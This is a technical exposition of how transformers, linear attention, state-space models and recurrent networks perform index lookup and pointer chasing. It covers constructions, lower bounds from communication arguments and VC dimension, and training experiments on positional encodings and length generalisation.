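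At position 4, the head that favours odd positions has the scores 1, −1, 1, −1. Positions 1 and 3 tie, so the tie-breaking rule selects position 3, and the head returns 9. The other head selects position 4, and the network discards its output. The signs also identify position 1, because the average of their negatives over the first $i$ positions is 1 when $i = 1$ and at most 1/3 when $i > 1$.

Average-hard and soft attention don't break ties in favor of the rightmost position, so the network has to build that rule into the scores. If the scores have a gap $\gamma$, it can add $\gamma j/n$ or $-\gamma/j$ to the score of position $j$. Both terms increase with $j$ by less than $\gamma$ in total, so a later position wins a tie but never outscores a position with a higher original score. Reversing the signs favors the leftmost position instead.

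The gap is now smaller, because two tied neighbours differ by only $\gamma/n$ with the first term and by about $\gamma/j^2$ with the second. For scores with a gap of 1, Yang and colleagues compensate under soft attention with a multiplier of $6n$ or $3n^2$ respectively, which is 6,144 or about 3.1 million at 1,024 positions. With the second term, no position needs to know the input length, and the network can compute $1/j$ from the alternating signs. But its multiplier is as large as the squares in the quadratic encoding, so under soft attention the alternating signs keep the numbers much smaller only if the length is available.

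### Two layers make an induction head

A previous-position read followed by a content lookup is enough to build an induction head, which predicts the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current one. In the first layer, each position copies the symbol before it into a spare coordinate. In the second, the query is the current symbol, the key is the copied predecessor, and the value is the symbol at the position itself. (The *Cookbook* has the labels "query" and "key" the wrong way round at this step.)

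Yang and colleagues use the example string ACABDACDCA. At the last position, the query is A. Positions 2, 4 and 7 each come right after an A, and they hold C, B and C. The rightmost rule selects position 7, so the prediction is C. Without a tie-breaking term, average-hard attention would return a mixture of two thirds C and one third B, which shows what has followed A most often instead of what followed it most recently.

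The symbol B first appears at position 4, so no predecessor matches it. All visible scores are 0, the rightmost rule selects position 4, and the prediction is B. The *Cookbook* defines the task so that this is the right answer.

According to the *Cookbook*, no single-layer transformer can perform the task if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length, so a small model needs at least two layers.

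### Following pointers

The indices in the example can also serve as pointers. Position 2 holds a 1, position 1 holds a 3, and position 3 holds a 4, so the path from position 2 is 1, 3, 4. It ends there because position 4 points to itself.

To follow a path, a layer uses the index as the value as well as the query. Each position then fetches the pointer stored at its target:

$$(3,1,4,4)\ \longmapsto\ (4,3,4,4)$$

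Position 2 now points to position 3, two steps along its path. Fetching the original indices again in the next layer would advance every pointer by one step, but fetching the new pointers, which already cover two steps, advances every pointer to step four. This second method, called pointer doubling, covers $2^m$ steps after $m$ layers, compared with $m+1$ for the first, so 1,024 steps take 10 layers instead of 1,023. One further lookup reads the value at the end. If the number of steps is not a power of two, a second head can keep a running pointer and advance it only in the layers that correspond to a 1 in the number's binary form.

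A causal mask blocks this in the example, since positions 1 and 3 point ahead. If all pointers lead backwards, the mask doesn't interfere, because every target is visible. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a causally masked transformer with one head per layer and constant width can follow a chain of $k$ induction steps in $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers. For $k=1$ these are the two layers of an ordinary induction head, and each doubling of $k$ adds one layer. They also show that, if a conjecture about parallel computation holds, the depth must grow in proportion to $\log k$ unless the width times the number of heads grows almost as fast as $k$. This lower bound covers chains whose length grows as a power of the input length, up to its square root.

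### When a mask rules out doubling

Doubling needs intermediate positions that can combine two steps before anyone asks for the result. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, construct a task that denies a masked model this chance. The prompt lists $L$ functions as tables, with the function applied last coming first, and ends with a query that has several parts $w_1, w_2, \dots$. In outline, the model has to compute

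$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \qquad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1}).$$

An entry in the table of $f_1$ could read the earlier table of $f_2$, but which entry it needs depends on $w_2$, which comes at the end of the prompt. Only the last token can attend to the whole query, and it has to make its lookups one after another. Without a causal mask, the table entries can also attend to the query, and a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough.

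The theorem says that a masked transformer with $L$ layers cannot solve the task if

$$H\,d\,p \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of coordinates per head and $p$ the number of bits per coordinate. The number of layers may grow with $n$, but only about as fast as $\log\log n$. The proof depends on no unproven conjecture and allows the feed-forward steps to compute any function at all. One extra layer changes everything: with $L+1$ layers, a number of parameters that grows as a power of $\log n$ is enough.

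The proof treats each table as a player in a line and each layer as a round of messages. A player can answer questions from players further right, but the mask prevents it from remembering those questions in the next round. Since the messages are short, many different versions of $f_L$ produce the same messages, so after $L$ rounds the last player cannot tell these versions apart.

The bound is weak for real models. The exponent is 1/256 for two layers. A single head with 64 coordinates of 16 bits has $Hdp = 1{,}024$, so the theorem applies to it only for prompts of at least $1{,}024^{256} = 2^{2560}$ tokens. The result shows that masked depth cannot always be compressed, but it cannot be used to predict where a given model will fail.

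The proof also requires the limit on precision. Kozachinskiy and colleagues noted in July 2026 that nobody had proved a comparable bound for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision, even with a mask. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong enough lower bound for unmasked transformers would settle long-standing open problems about circuits.

A model can get around the bound with chain of thought, generating each intermediate index as a token and using that token as the query in the next pass. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can solve their task in $L$ such steps.

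| Setting | Layers for $k$ steps |
|---|---|
| One step per layer | about $k$ |
| Doubling without a mask | about $\log_2 k$ |
| Causal mask, chain of induction steps | $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ |
| Causal mask, functions in reverse order and query last | more than $k$ for a small model; $k+1$ suffice |
| Chain of thought | 1, with $k$ generated steps |

### Why pointers need rounding

A small error in a value stays small if nothing else depends on it. An error in a pointer moves the next read. With the quadratic encoding, a pointer that is off by $\epsilon$ puts the peak of the scores at $q+\epsilon$, and the gap between the target and its nearest competitor falls from 1 to

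$$(1-|\epsilon|)^2 - \epsilon^2 = 1 - 2|\epsilon|.$$

At $|\epsilon| = 1/2$ two positions tie.

Soft attention with scores multiplied by 3 introduces errors along the same path from position 2. The starting pointer is exactly 1. The first read should return 3 but returns 2.91, because position 2 contributes a little of the index it stores, 1. The second read starts from 2.91 and should return 4 but returns 3.76. At 3.76, the gap between the two highest scores, after multiplication, is 1.58, down from 3 at the first read. The last read should return the 4 stored at position 4, but it mixes in enough of the neighboring 9 to return 4.85, which rounds to 5.

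If a feed-forward network rounds the pointer after each read, the first read's 2.91 becomes 3. The second read, starting from exactly 3, returns 3.86, which becomes 4. The last read returns 4.24, which rounds to the correct 4. Each read still makes an error, but the error no longer affects the next read. Rounding has to happen before the error reaches 1/2, so rounding once at the end of a long chain is too late. With binary codes, rounding takes only two ReLUs per bit, or 20 for a pointer to any of 1,024 positions.

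### A tape made of old tokens

A Turing machine has a tape, which is a row of cells, and a head that, at each step, reads a cell, writes a symbol and moves one cell left or right. A transformer that generates text cannot overwrite its earlier tokens, so to simulate the machine it can generate one token per step that records the symbol written and the move. The tape then exists only as a log, and reading a cell means finding the most recent write to that cell.

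Suppose the head starts at cell 1 and alternates between two cells:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Symbol written | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | to be decided |
| Move | right | left | right | left | to be decided |

At step 5, the network first computes the cell number by counting the moves to the right and to the left, using averaging as above, and taking the difference. It then looks for earlier steps with the same cell number and finds steps 1 and 3. The rightmost rule returns 9, the current content. The leftmost rule returns the outdated 7, and average-hard attention returns their average, 8, which is on neither cell.

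Strobl and colleagues give a complete mechanism for this kind of read, a match on a stored number that returns the latest hit. Write $u$ for the number sought and $v$ for the number stored at position $j$. The quadratic score needs $v^2$, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly. A preliminary lookup gets it by attending to position $v$ and copying the square from that position's encoding. The score then includes a tie-breaking term, and after removal of the common factor $1/n^2$ and the constant $u^2$ it is

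$$-(v-u)^2 + \frac{j}{2n}.$$

With $n=5$ and $u=1$, the scores for steps 1 to 4 are 0.1, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, so step 3 has the highest score. The tie-breaking term is always less than 1/2, which is half the gap between a match and a mismatch.

A tape read must also handle cells that the head has never visited. Strobl and colleagues place an extra position before the input and give it a score of −1/4. Every match scores at least 0 and every mismatch less than −1/2, so this position gets the attention exactly when nothing matches. When the head reaches cell 3 for the first time, the four scores are −3.9, −0.8, −3.7 and −0.6. All are below −1/4, so the extra position gets the attention, and a feed-forward step supplies a default such as the blank symbol.

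Proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines differ mainly in how they compare the cell numbers, which averaging produces with a different denominator at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal use the layer-norm hash to retrieve the last symbol written to a cell. Strobl and colleagues point out that Pérez and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative of its absolute value, which standard attention doesn't offer. Strobl and colleagues recover whole numbers first, which needs neither change to the architecture but leaves tied steps only about $1/(2n^3)$ apart in raw score, or $5\times10^{-10}$ at 1,024 steps.

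### Loops and programming languages

The looped transformer of Giannou and colleagues needs no log. It feeds its output back in as its next input, so it can overwrite memory, and each cell holds only its current value. One pass through the layers executes one instruction. A lookup fetches the instruction at the address in the program counter. The instruction contains the addresses of two memory cells, and further lookups fetch their contents. The network subtracts one from the other, writes the result back, and either increases the counter by one or jumps to another address, depending on the sign of the result. Each operand's address therefore comes from an earlier lookup, and repeating the loop can chain any number of lookups with the same weights.

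Writing such matrices by hand is laborious, so researchers also describe constructions in RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its `select` operation compares the query at each position with the keys at all positions and marks the matches. Its `aggregate` operation then averages the values at the marked positions. An index lookup selects only the position whose number equals the index, so `aggregate` returns the value there. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

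Strobl and colleagues define variants of RASP that combine the two operations into one, which picks the leftmost or rightmost match and returns a default value if there is none. They use index lookup so often in their programs that they abbreviate it to `in(src(i))`, the input symbol at the computed position `src(i)`. They prove that every S-RASP program runs on an average-hard transformer whose positional encoding contains $i/n$, $(i/n)^2$ and $1/(i+2)$, with positions numbered from 0.

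Comparing the variants shows what position numbers contribute. Without them, transformers with unique-hard attention and masks can rotate a string by one symbol but cannot reverse it. With position numbers that they can add, subtract and test for equality, programs can reverse or duplicate any stretch of text. Programs that can also compute running totals can replace a whole string with whichever of two letters occurs more often in it, which the variant without totals cannot do.

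## Where the index stands in the input, and which architectures can read it

A single index $i$ can come after the data, as in the single-index lookups above, or before it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues study both orders for a string $\sigma$ of $n$ bits. When the index comes first, the model answers at a special end token after the data. With the values 7, 2, 9, 4 and the index 3, the answer is 9 in both orders, but which networks can find it depends on the order.

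### One softmax layer or two

With the index last, one small softmax layer is enough, as the earlier constructions show.

With the index first, the end token has to answer, and in a one-layer network its query is the same for every input. Its attention output is a fraction,

$$\frac{\alpha(i)+\beta(\sigma)}{\gamma(i)+\rho(\sigma)},$$

in which $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ come from the index token and $\beta$ and $\rho$ from the data. For the values 7, 2, 9, 4, the data contribute the same blend whether the index is 1 or 3. The feed-forward network would have to recover any one of the values from that blend, and a small network cannot do so for long inputs. In a single layer, each attention score compares only two tokens, whereas this task involves three: the end token, the index token and the token that holds the answer.

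A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, every data token attends to the index token and copies $i$. The positional encoding can give the index token $100n^2$ times the weight of any other token. The others share about $1/(100n)$ of the weight, so the copied index is off by at most about 0.01. With softmax, this requires a score gap of $\ln(100n^2)$, which is 18.5 at 1,024 positions.

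The first layer's feed-forward network then compares the copied index with the token's own position number. The two differ by at most 0.01 at the target and by at least 0.99 elsewhere. The network writes a large marker next to the value at the target and zeros at all other positions. In the example, the four data tokens have all copied a number close to 3, and their positions differ from it by about 2, 1, 0 and 1, so only the third token keeps its value, 9. In the second layer, the end token attends to the marked token and copies the 9. This works under a causal mask because information only moves from left to right.

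Softmax attention also has a simpler two-layer solution, in which the end token copies the index in the first layer and performs an ordinary lookup in the second. But the version with markers works for more architectures, because none of its queries has to depend on $i$.

### The hidden state as a message

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each step. If the index comes first, a single small recurrent layer can do the lookup. It stores the 3, compares it with the position number at each step, and saves the value when the two match. After the network reads the 9, its state holds the index 3 and the answer 9, and reading the 4 changes neither.

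When the index comes last, the network's state has to preserve every value, because any of them might be needed. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this by splitting the input between two people. Alice has $N$ bits of data, Bob has the index, and both have a copy of the network. Alice runs the network on the data and sends Bob the resulting state. If the state has $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each, the message is $mp$ bits long. Bob runs his copy from that state on the index and reads off the answer.

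Alice's message doesn't depend on Bob's index. Bob could therefore restart from the same state with each index in turn and recover all $N$ bits. Two different strings can't share a state, because they differ at some position and the network would give the same answer for both when asked about it. There are $2^N$ strings and at most $2^{mp}$ states, so

$$mp \ge N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{N}{p}.$$

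For 1,024 bits of data and 16-bit numbers, the state needs at least 64 coordinates. If the data are 1,024 decimal digits instead, there are $10^{1024}$ possible strings, and the minimum rises to 213. If the index comes first, the same argument sets almost no minimum, because Alice now holds the index and can send it in ten bits.

The proof holds however the network updates its state, so a larger feed-forward network or a better positional encoding does not help. It covers LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and state-space models such as Mamba, whose new state is a linear function of the old one. Stacking layers helps only by increasing the total size of the state.

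Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a known result that the message must still grow in proportion to $N$ even if Bob only has to be right with a probability of, say, two thirds. For random bits and random indices, the message needs at least $N(1-H(\epsilon))$ bits at error rate $\epsilon$, where $H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$. At 90% accuracy this is $0.53N$, or 34 coordinates instead of 64.

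### Unlimited precision

A bit-counting argument fails if the state can hold real numbers of unlimited precision, because a single number can then store a string of any length in its binary digits, for example 0.1011 for the bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use a measure they call causal complexity to prove that small recurrent networks still cannot recover the $i$-th digit.

Suppose a masked layer's output at the current position can be computed in $t$ operations from the current input and $r$ real numbers, called a fingerprint, that replace all earlier inputs. The layer's causal complexity is the smallest possible value of $r+t$, or the layer's width if that is larger. The permitted operations are basic arithmetic, exponentials and comparisons, but not rounding, which could isolate the $i$-th digit of a number in a few steps.

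The theorem states that no fixed number of layers can retrieve the indexed value when the index comes at the end of the input, if the layers' causal complexity grows more slowly than every power of $n$. The proof uses the VC dimension of a family of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

1. The mask keeps earlier tokens from seeing the index, so the fingerprints in all layers depend only on the data.
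2. What remains is a short program that takes the fingerprints and the index and outputs one bit. Each choice of fingerprints gives one function of the index.
3. If the network is always correct, the fingerprints of a string make the program output that string's bits on the indices 1 to $n$. All $2^n$ strings are possible inputs, so every pattern of answers occurs, and the VC dimension is at least $n$.
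4. A known theorem limits the VC dimension of a program with $t$ operations and $r$ adjustable real numbers to a constant times $t^2r^2$. If $t$ and $r$ grow more slowly than every power of $n$, this limit eventually falls below $n$.

The argument requires causal complexity to grow at least as fast as the fourth root of $n$. That root is only 5.7 at 1,024 positions and 32 at a million, and the constant factor is unknown, so the bound $N/p$ is much more informative about a network that runs on real hardware. The newer theorem establishes that the obstacle does not come from rounding alone.

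For recurrent networks and state-space models, the fingerprint is the hidden state. Linear attention replaces the exponential in softmax with a product of two separate factors. If $\phi$ is a simple function with positive outputs, the output at position $i$ is

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} \mathbf{v}_j\,\phi(\mathbf{k}_j)^{\top}\phi(\mathbf{q}_i)}{\sum_{j\le i}\phi(\mathbf{k}_j)^{\top}\phi(\mathbf{q}_i)}.$$

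The query factors out of both sums, so the layer can compress the data into one $d\times d$ matrix (the sum of the $\mathbf{v}_j\phi(\mathbf{k}_j)^{\top}$) and one vector of $d$ numbers before the index arrives. The exponential in softmax does not factor this way, so a softmax layer has to keep the individual keys and values.

The same VC argument rules out a single small softmax or linear-attention layer when the index comes first, because $\beta(\sigma)$ and $\rho(\sigma)$ are the only numbers in the fraction above that carry the data. A single state-space layer fails for a similar reason. Each data token applies a linear map plus a constant to the state, and any sequence of such maps combines into one matrix and one vector. An ordinary recurrent network avoids this limitation because its nonlinear update can compare the stored index with each position as it reads the input.

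The table gives the number of layers that Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient when the layers' size grows more slowly than every power of $n$.

| Architecture | Index first | Index last |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, with or without a causal mask | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention without a mask | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention with a causal mask | 2 | no fixed number suffices |
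| State-space model | 2 | no fixed number suffices |
| Recurrent network | 1 | no fixed number suffices |

The proof leaves out Mamba's optional layer normalization, which uses a square root, an operation the proof does not permit. Kozachinskiy and colleagues expect that other known bounds on VC dimension could cover this case with more technical work.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) also count real-valued coordinates without limiting their precision. Their task is to predict a noisy number that depends on one earlier input vector, chosen by a routing rule. If the rule depends on content, linear attention and state-space models with simple linear gates accumulate avoidable error in proportion to the sequence length, at any width and any fixed depth. Softmax attention avoids this error. State-space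 models with sigmoid gates can match it but need exponentially more width.

If position alone determines which vector to retrieve, state-space models can match attention's error rate with less memory by using a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the most recent tokens. An index lookup is closer to the case where content determines the vector, because its target changes with the input.

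### Why removing the mask rescues linear attention

Without a mask, the data tokens can attend to an index at the end of the input. The information they pass on can then depend on $i$, so the first step of the proof fails.

Linear attention can use this to run the two-layer solution from right to left. In the first layer, all tokens copy the index from the last position, and the feed-forward network marks the target. In the second layer, the last token reads the marked value. A small linear-attention layer can't match many different queries with many different keys, but it can give a large weight to one token whose key is large. Marking the target reduces the lookup to this simpler operation. Linear attention has no exponential to turn a modest score into a large weight, so this solution needs large numbers. The weight of $100n^2$ is about 105 million at 1,024 positions.

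One layer is still not enough. The last token can attend to the whole input with or without a mask, so the mask does not affect a one-layer network's answer.

A language model that generates text from left to right can't drop its mask. Judging by the table, putting the index before the data also works, and two small masked layers of linear attention are then enough. Repeating the data after the index would have the same effect but make the input longer.

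### Key-value pairs in varying order

A table can also include its indices, as in "1: 7, 2: 2, 3: 9, 4: 4". Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, study five ways of presenting such a table before a requested key, where a key is the argument of a function and its value is the result. They call a transformer small if the number of heads times the width times the bits per number grows only as a power of $\log n$.

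| Format | Example with requested key 3 | Does one small layer suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 7, 2, 9, 4, then 3 | yes |
| Each pair in one token, in order | (1,7), (2,2), (3,9), (4,4), then 3 | yes |
| Each pair in one token, any order | (4,4), (1,7), (3,9), (2,2), then 3 | yes |
| Keys and values in separate tokens, in order | 1, 7, 2, 2, 3, 9, 4, 4, then 3 | yes |
| Keys and values in separate tokens, any order | 4, 4, 1, 7, 3, 9, 2, 2, then 3 | no |

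The values-only format is an ordinary index lookup. When each pair occupies one token, the layer can search by content, so the order doesn't matter. When keys and values occupy separate tokens but appear in order, the layer doesn't need the written keys, because a value's position already determines its key. For all four formats, Strobl and colleagues construct a one-layer, single-head transformer of width four.

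In the last format, the key for the 9 is 3, which comes from the token before it, not from the 9 itself or its position. As with an index at the start, the answer depends on three tokens, but each attention score in a single layer compares only two.

The lower bound again splits the input between two people. Alice holds the $n$ values, Bob holds the keys, and the requested key is fixed in advance. Bob's keys can point to any of Alice's values, so the message must distinguish all $n^n$ possible lists of values, which takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. Alice can simulate her half of a one-layer transformer by sending her share of the softmax sums. With $h$ heads, width $d$ and $p$ bits per number, this takes at most $3hdp$ bits, so

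$$hdp \ge \tfrac13\, n\log_2 n.$$

For 1,024 pairs, one head and 16-bit numbers, the width must be at least 214.

One large softmax layer can do this lookup. Strobl and colleagues use $2n+2$ coordinates, most of them for one-hot positions, and give a token that contains the number $v$ the score $\ln(v+1)$. The token's attention weight is then proportional to $v+1$, so the attention output lists the whole input, one coordinate per token, up to a common factor. A large feed-forward network finds the answer in that list. The solution depends on softmax spreading its weight across tokens, which causes errors in other lookups. With hard attention, no single layer of any size can do the lookup when $n$ is at least 4.

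Two layers, which can work like an induction head, need only one head and a width of seven.

### Restoring retrieval to a recurrent model

Chain of thought lets transformers follow long chains of pointers, but it does not restore data that a recurrent network has lost. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than $n$ fails at index lookup on long inputs, however many intermediate tokens it generates. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob can generate those tokens from Alice's message, so they add no information about the data.

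Other tasks can contain a hidden index lookup, such as deciding whether a graph is a tree (exactly one path connects each pair of nodes). Wen and colleagues take a string of bits and create one node per bit, plus two hubs. A line connects each bit's node to one hub if the bit is 0 and to the other if it is 1. One more line, which comes last in the input, connects the nodes of bits $k$ and $k+1$. The graph is a tree exactly when these two bits differ, because the last line then joins the two hubs' groups. The network must already have stored the values of both bits when it reads that line, since their positions aren't given until then.

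Wen and colleagues prove that either of two additions restores the lookup. With the first, a search tool, the network generates a regular expression (a text pattern in a standard notation), and a separate program runs it on the original input and adds the result to the text. For index $k$, the expression skips $k-1$ tokens and returns the next one, so a network of constant size is enough.

The tool must be able to search by position. A tool that only finds what follows a given token fails when the same filler token follows every value, as in 7, x, 2, x, 9, x, 4, x. Searching for what follows any value returns x, and searching for what follows x returns 2, from the first occurrence of x. Neither result helps the network find the value at a chosen position.

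The second addition is a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent network, which lets the network solve index lookup without chain of thought. With chain of thought, either addition also lets the network simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine. But the transformer layer keeps a vector for every token, so the memory again grows with the input, and the search tool needs access to the stored text.

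A test with language models gave a similar result. Wen and colleagues compared Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, with two models distilled from it: a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers. They selected 350 HotpotQA questions that all three models answered correctly when given only the two relevant paragraphs. Adding up to six other paragraphs in random order hurt Mamba the most and the hybrid much less. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the performance of all three models stayed stable, so the longer input alone did not cause the decline.

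### Is the comparison fair?

Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a transformer can consult $N$ stored vectors, whereas a recurrent network has a single state of fixed size. They reply that researchers usually compare language models with the same number of parameters, such as a transformer and a state-space model with 7 billion each, so it is natural to ask what each architecture can compute at a given size.

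This is a good answer for parameters but not for memory. While a masked transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Because these carry information from the data to the index, the argument with Alice and Bob applies to them too, and they must hold at least $N$ bits. With binary position codes and 1,024 one-bit values, they take up 11,264 bits, eleven times the minimum for a recurrent state. Attention's advantage is that its memory grows with the input while the number of parameters barely changes; the theorems do not show that it uses memory more efficiently. Comparing models with equal parameters ignores this difference in memory, which matters to anyone who chose a recurrent model because its memory stays fixed.

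The minimum is also easy to meet at moderate lengths. A state of 128 numbers with 64 bits each meets it for up to 8,192 bits of data, and a single linear-attention head with a $64\times64$ state matrix has 4,096 numbers. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such states hold in practice. They trained single layers to recall values from random key-value pairs, which is a content lookup. The number of pairs recalled grew roughly in proportion to state size, at about one pair per 32 numbers when there were 4,096 possible values. Each value then carries 12 bits, so each number in the state stored less than half a bit of value data, far below the 16 or 32 bits it occupies.

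Even so, a linear-attention variant called DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018, each with a state of about 130,000 numbers, the size of one layer's state in their language models. Yet after ordinary language-model training, a linear-attention model did not reliably copy text from its context, while a comparable softmax model did.

Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text gives too little incentive to learn recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context. They then repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to tokens that long context helps predict. Without a larger state, their model then matched the prediction loss of a softmax model with standard training on rare pairs at long distances, though it became slightly worse at general language modeling.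 At the lengths they tested, training limited recall more than storage did, but with a fixed state, storage must become the tighter limit once the input is long enough.

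## Training a small model to do the lookup

A construction proves that some setting of the weights performs an index lookup, but training still has to find one. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on examples, a method called gradient descent. The resulting weights may work only on inputs like those examples, or not at all.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard were correct much more often than predictions that it would be easy, many of which rest on hand-built constructions. Index lookup was one of the tasks correctly predicted to be easy. A four-layer transformer with rotary encodings learned it on lists of up to 256 items. The same architecture failed when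 it had to look up several values and combine them, for instance to report whether all were 1, although five of the seven theories class that task as easy too.

### Which architectures learn it

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained networks of width 16 to return one bit from a string of 8, 16, 32 or 64 random bits. The index came either before or after the string. They tested 23 configurations, each a combination of architecture, number of layers and index order, and trained each one five times from different random starting weights. Each run lasted up to 500 rounds of 50,000 new examples. A run counted as a success only if the network at some point answered all 2,000 held-out test examples correctly.

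Eight of the configurations have a known solution of small, constant size. For the other 15, the theorems rule out such a solution for long inputs.

| Successful runs | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small solution known | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| No small solution for long inputs | 70 of 75 | 51 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

The first group therefore succeeded in 158 of 160 runs. The two failed runs used a two-layer softmax transformer without a mask and a two-layer Mamba model, both with 64 bits and the index first.

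Linear attention did worse with a causal mask. With the index last, two layers without a mask succeeded in all five runs at 64 bits. With a mask, two layers never succeeded and averaged 77% accuracy, and four layers reached 85%. A single softmax layer with the index first failed even at 8 bits. It averaged 56% at 64 bits, close to the 55% or so it would score by always answering with the more common bit in the string.

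This pattern matches the theorems but does not confirm them. A single layer of GRU, the type of recurrent network in these tests, has a state of 16 numbers, or 512 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. That is eight times the size of the 64-bit string it has to store, yet the layer averaged only 66% when the index came last. The lower bound on memory therefore does not explain this failure. Either training did not produce a layer that uses the memory, or the layer's update rule cannot use it well. Kozachinskiy and colleagues warn that failure in training is not evidence of impossibility.

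The number of layers a solution needs does not predict how long training takes. At 64 bits, the one-layer softmax transformer with the index last took a median of 185 rounds, or about 9 million examples, to reach the researchers' stopping criterion. With the index first, two masked layers of linear attention took 33 rounds.

Bhattamishra and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2024 with longer inputs and an alphabet of 64 symbols. They put the index last and compared one-layer transformers of width 64 with LSTMs, linear transformers, Mamba and two other recurrent models. The recurrent models had up to six layers and widths of up to 256. The maximum input lengths were 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400. Each model trained on up to 16 million examples, with its learning rate tuned separately. The transformers reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand training steps. The recurrent models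 did worse at lengths over 100, even with ten times as many steps.

Here too, storage capacity was probably not the limit. A sequence of 400 symbols, each drawn from 64 possibilities, contains 2,400 bits, while a state of 256 numbers holds 4,096 bits even at 16 bits per number. Widening a two-layer Mamba model from 32 to 1,024 coordinates steadily improved its accuracy, but the widest model was still much less accurate than the small transformer. LSTMs performed at chance on sequences longer than 100 symbols, regardless of width.

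### Which positional encoding trains best

Before their main experiment, Kozachinskiy and colleagues compared positional encodings on nine configurations that have small solutions, with three runs each. They tested rotary encodings only on the four softmax configurations. Their quadratic encoding gives each token its position, scaled so that the last token is at 1, and the square of that scaled position.

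| Encoding | Perfect runs, 32 bits | Perfect runs, 64 bits | Average accuracy, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 27 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 98.5% |
| Sinusoidal | 23 of 27 | 18 of 27 | 94.3% |
| Rotary | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 95.0% |
| Learned | 17 of 27 | 8 of 27 | 87.1% |
| None | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 75.8% |

A learned encoding starts with a random vector for each position, which training then adjusts. It has no built-in relation between neighboring positions, so what the network learns about position 12 does not carry over to position 13. This probably explains why the learned encoding did much worse at 64 bits than at 32.

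Four of the nine configurations can work out positions without an encoding, from the order in which they process tokens: the GRU, Mamba, and the two masked attention models that have two layers and the index first. All three runs of each succeeded, giving the 12 successes in the last row. The other five configurations process the bits as an unordered collection. Their 15 runs all failed, averaging about 56% at 64 bits, again close to the score for guessing the more common bit.

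The comparison favors the quadratic encoding in one respect, because the token that holds the index $i$ contained $(i-1)/n$ and its square, which is nearly the same form as the positions. A network with any other encoding first had to learn to translate between two forms. Rotary encodings are less limited than six successes in 12 might suggest, since a transformer trained by Altabaa and colleagues learned the lookup with them at four times this length. But that network was 16 times as wide, and it counted as successful if one run in five got at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

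### A perfect score at one length

The successful models failed on strings of other lengths. Kozachinskiy and colleagues tested them, without further training, on strings half as long and twice as long. Models trained on 8-bit strings averaged 63% accuracy at 4 bits and 54% at 16 bits. Models trained on 64-bit strings averaged 51% at 32 bits and 50%, which is chance level, at 128 bits.

The positional encoding made this likely because it stays tied to the training length. The token that gives the answer always comes last, so its encoding was always (1, 1) during training. In a string of 32 bits, its encoding is about (0.5, 0.25), which always belonged to a bit during training. In a string of 128 bits, it is about (2, 4), which no token had during training. Each model was trained on only one length, so nothing discouraged it from relying on these particular numbers.

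Rescaling the encoding to each new length would keep the last token at (1, 1), but the score gap would shrink with the square of the length.

### Earlier remedies: random positions and marker tokens

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had already tried to solve the problem of unseen positions in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023). They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens but drew the position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and assigned them in increasing order. A four-token input might have the positions 58, 311, 902 and 1,740. The network was therefore trained on large position numbers without ever processing a long sequence.

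Randomizing the position encodings raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 algorithmic tasks, tested at lengths 41 to 500. On reversing a string, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy with one type of encoding rose from 58% to 95%. On duplicating a string, the best randomized version reached only 75%. The method requires setting an upper limit on the test length in advance.

Random position numbers also cause a problem for index lookup in particular, because they preserve the order of the tokens but not their count. In the example above, the third value is at position 902, so an index of 3 no longer matches it. The index would have to use the same random numbering, or the network would have to count the tokens itself.

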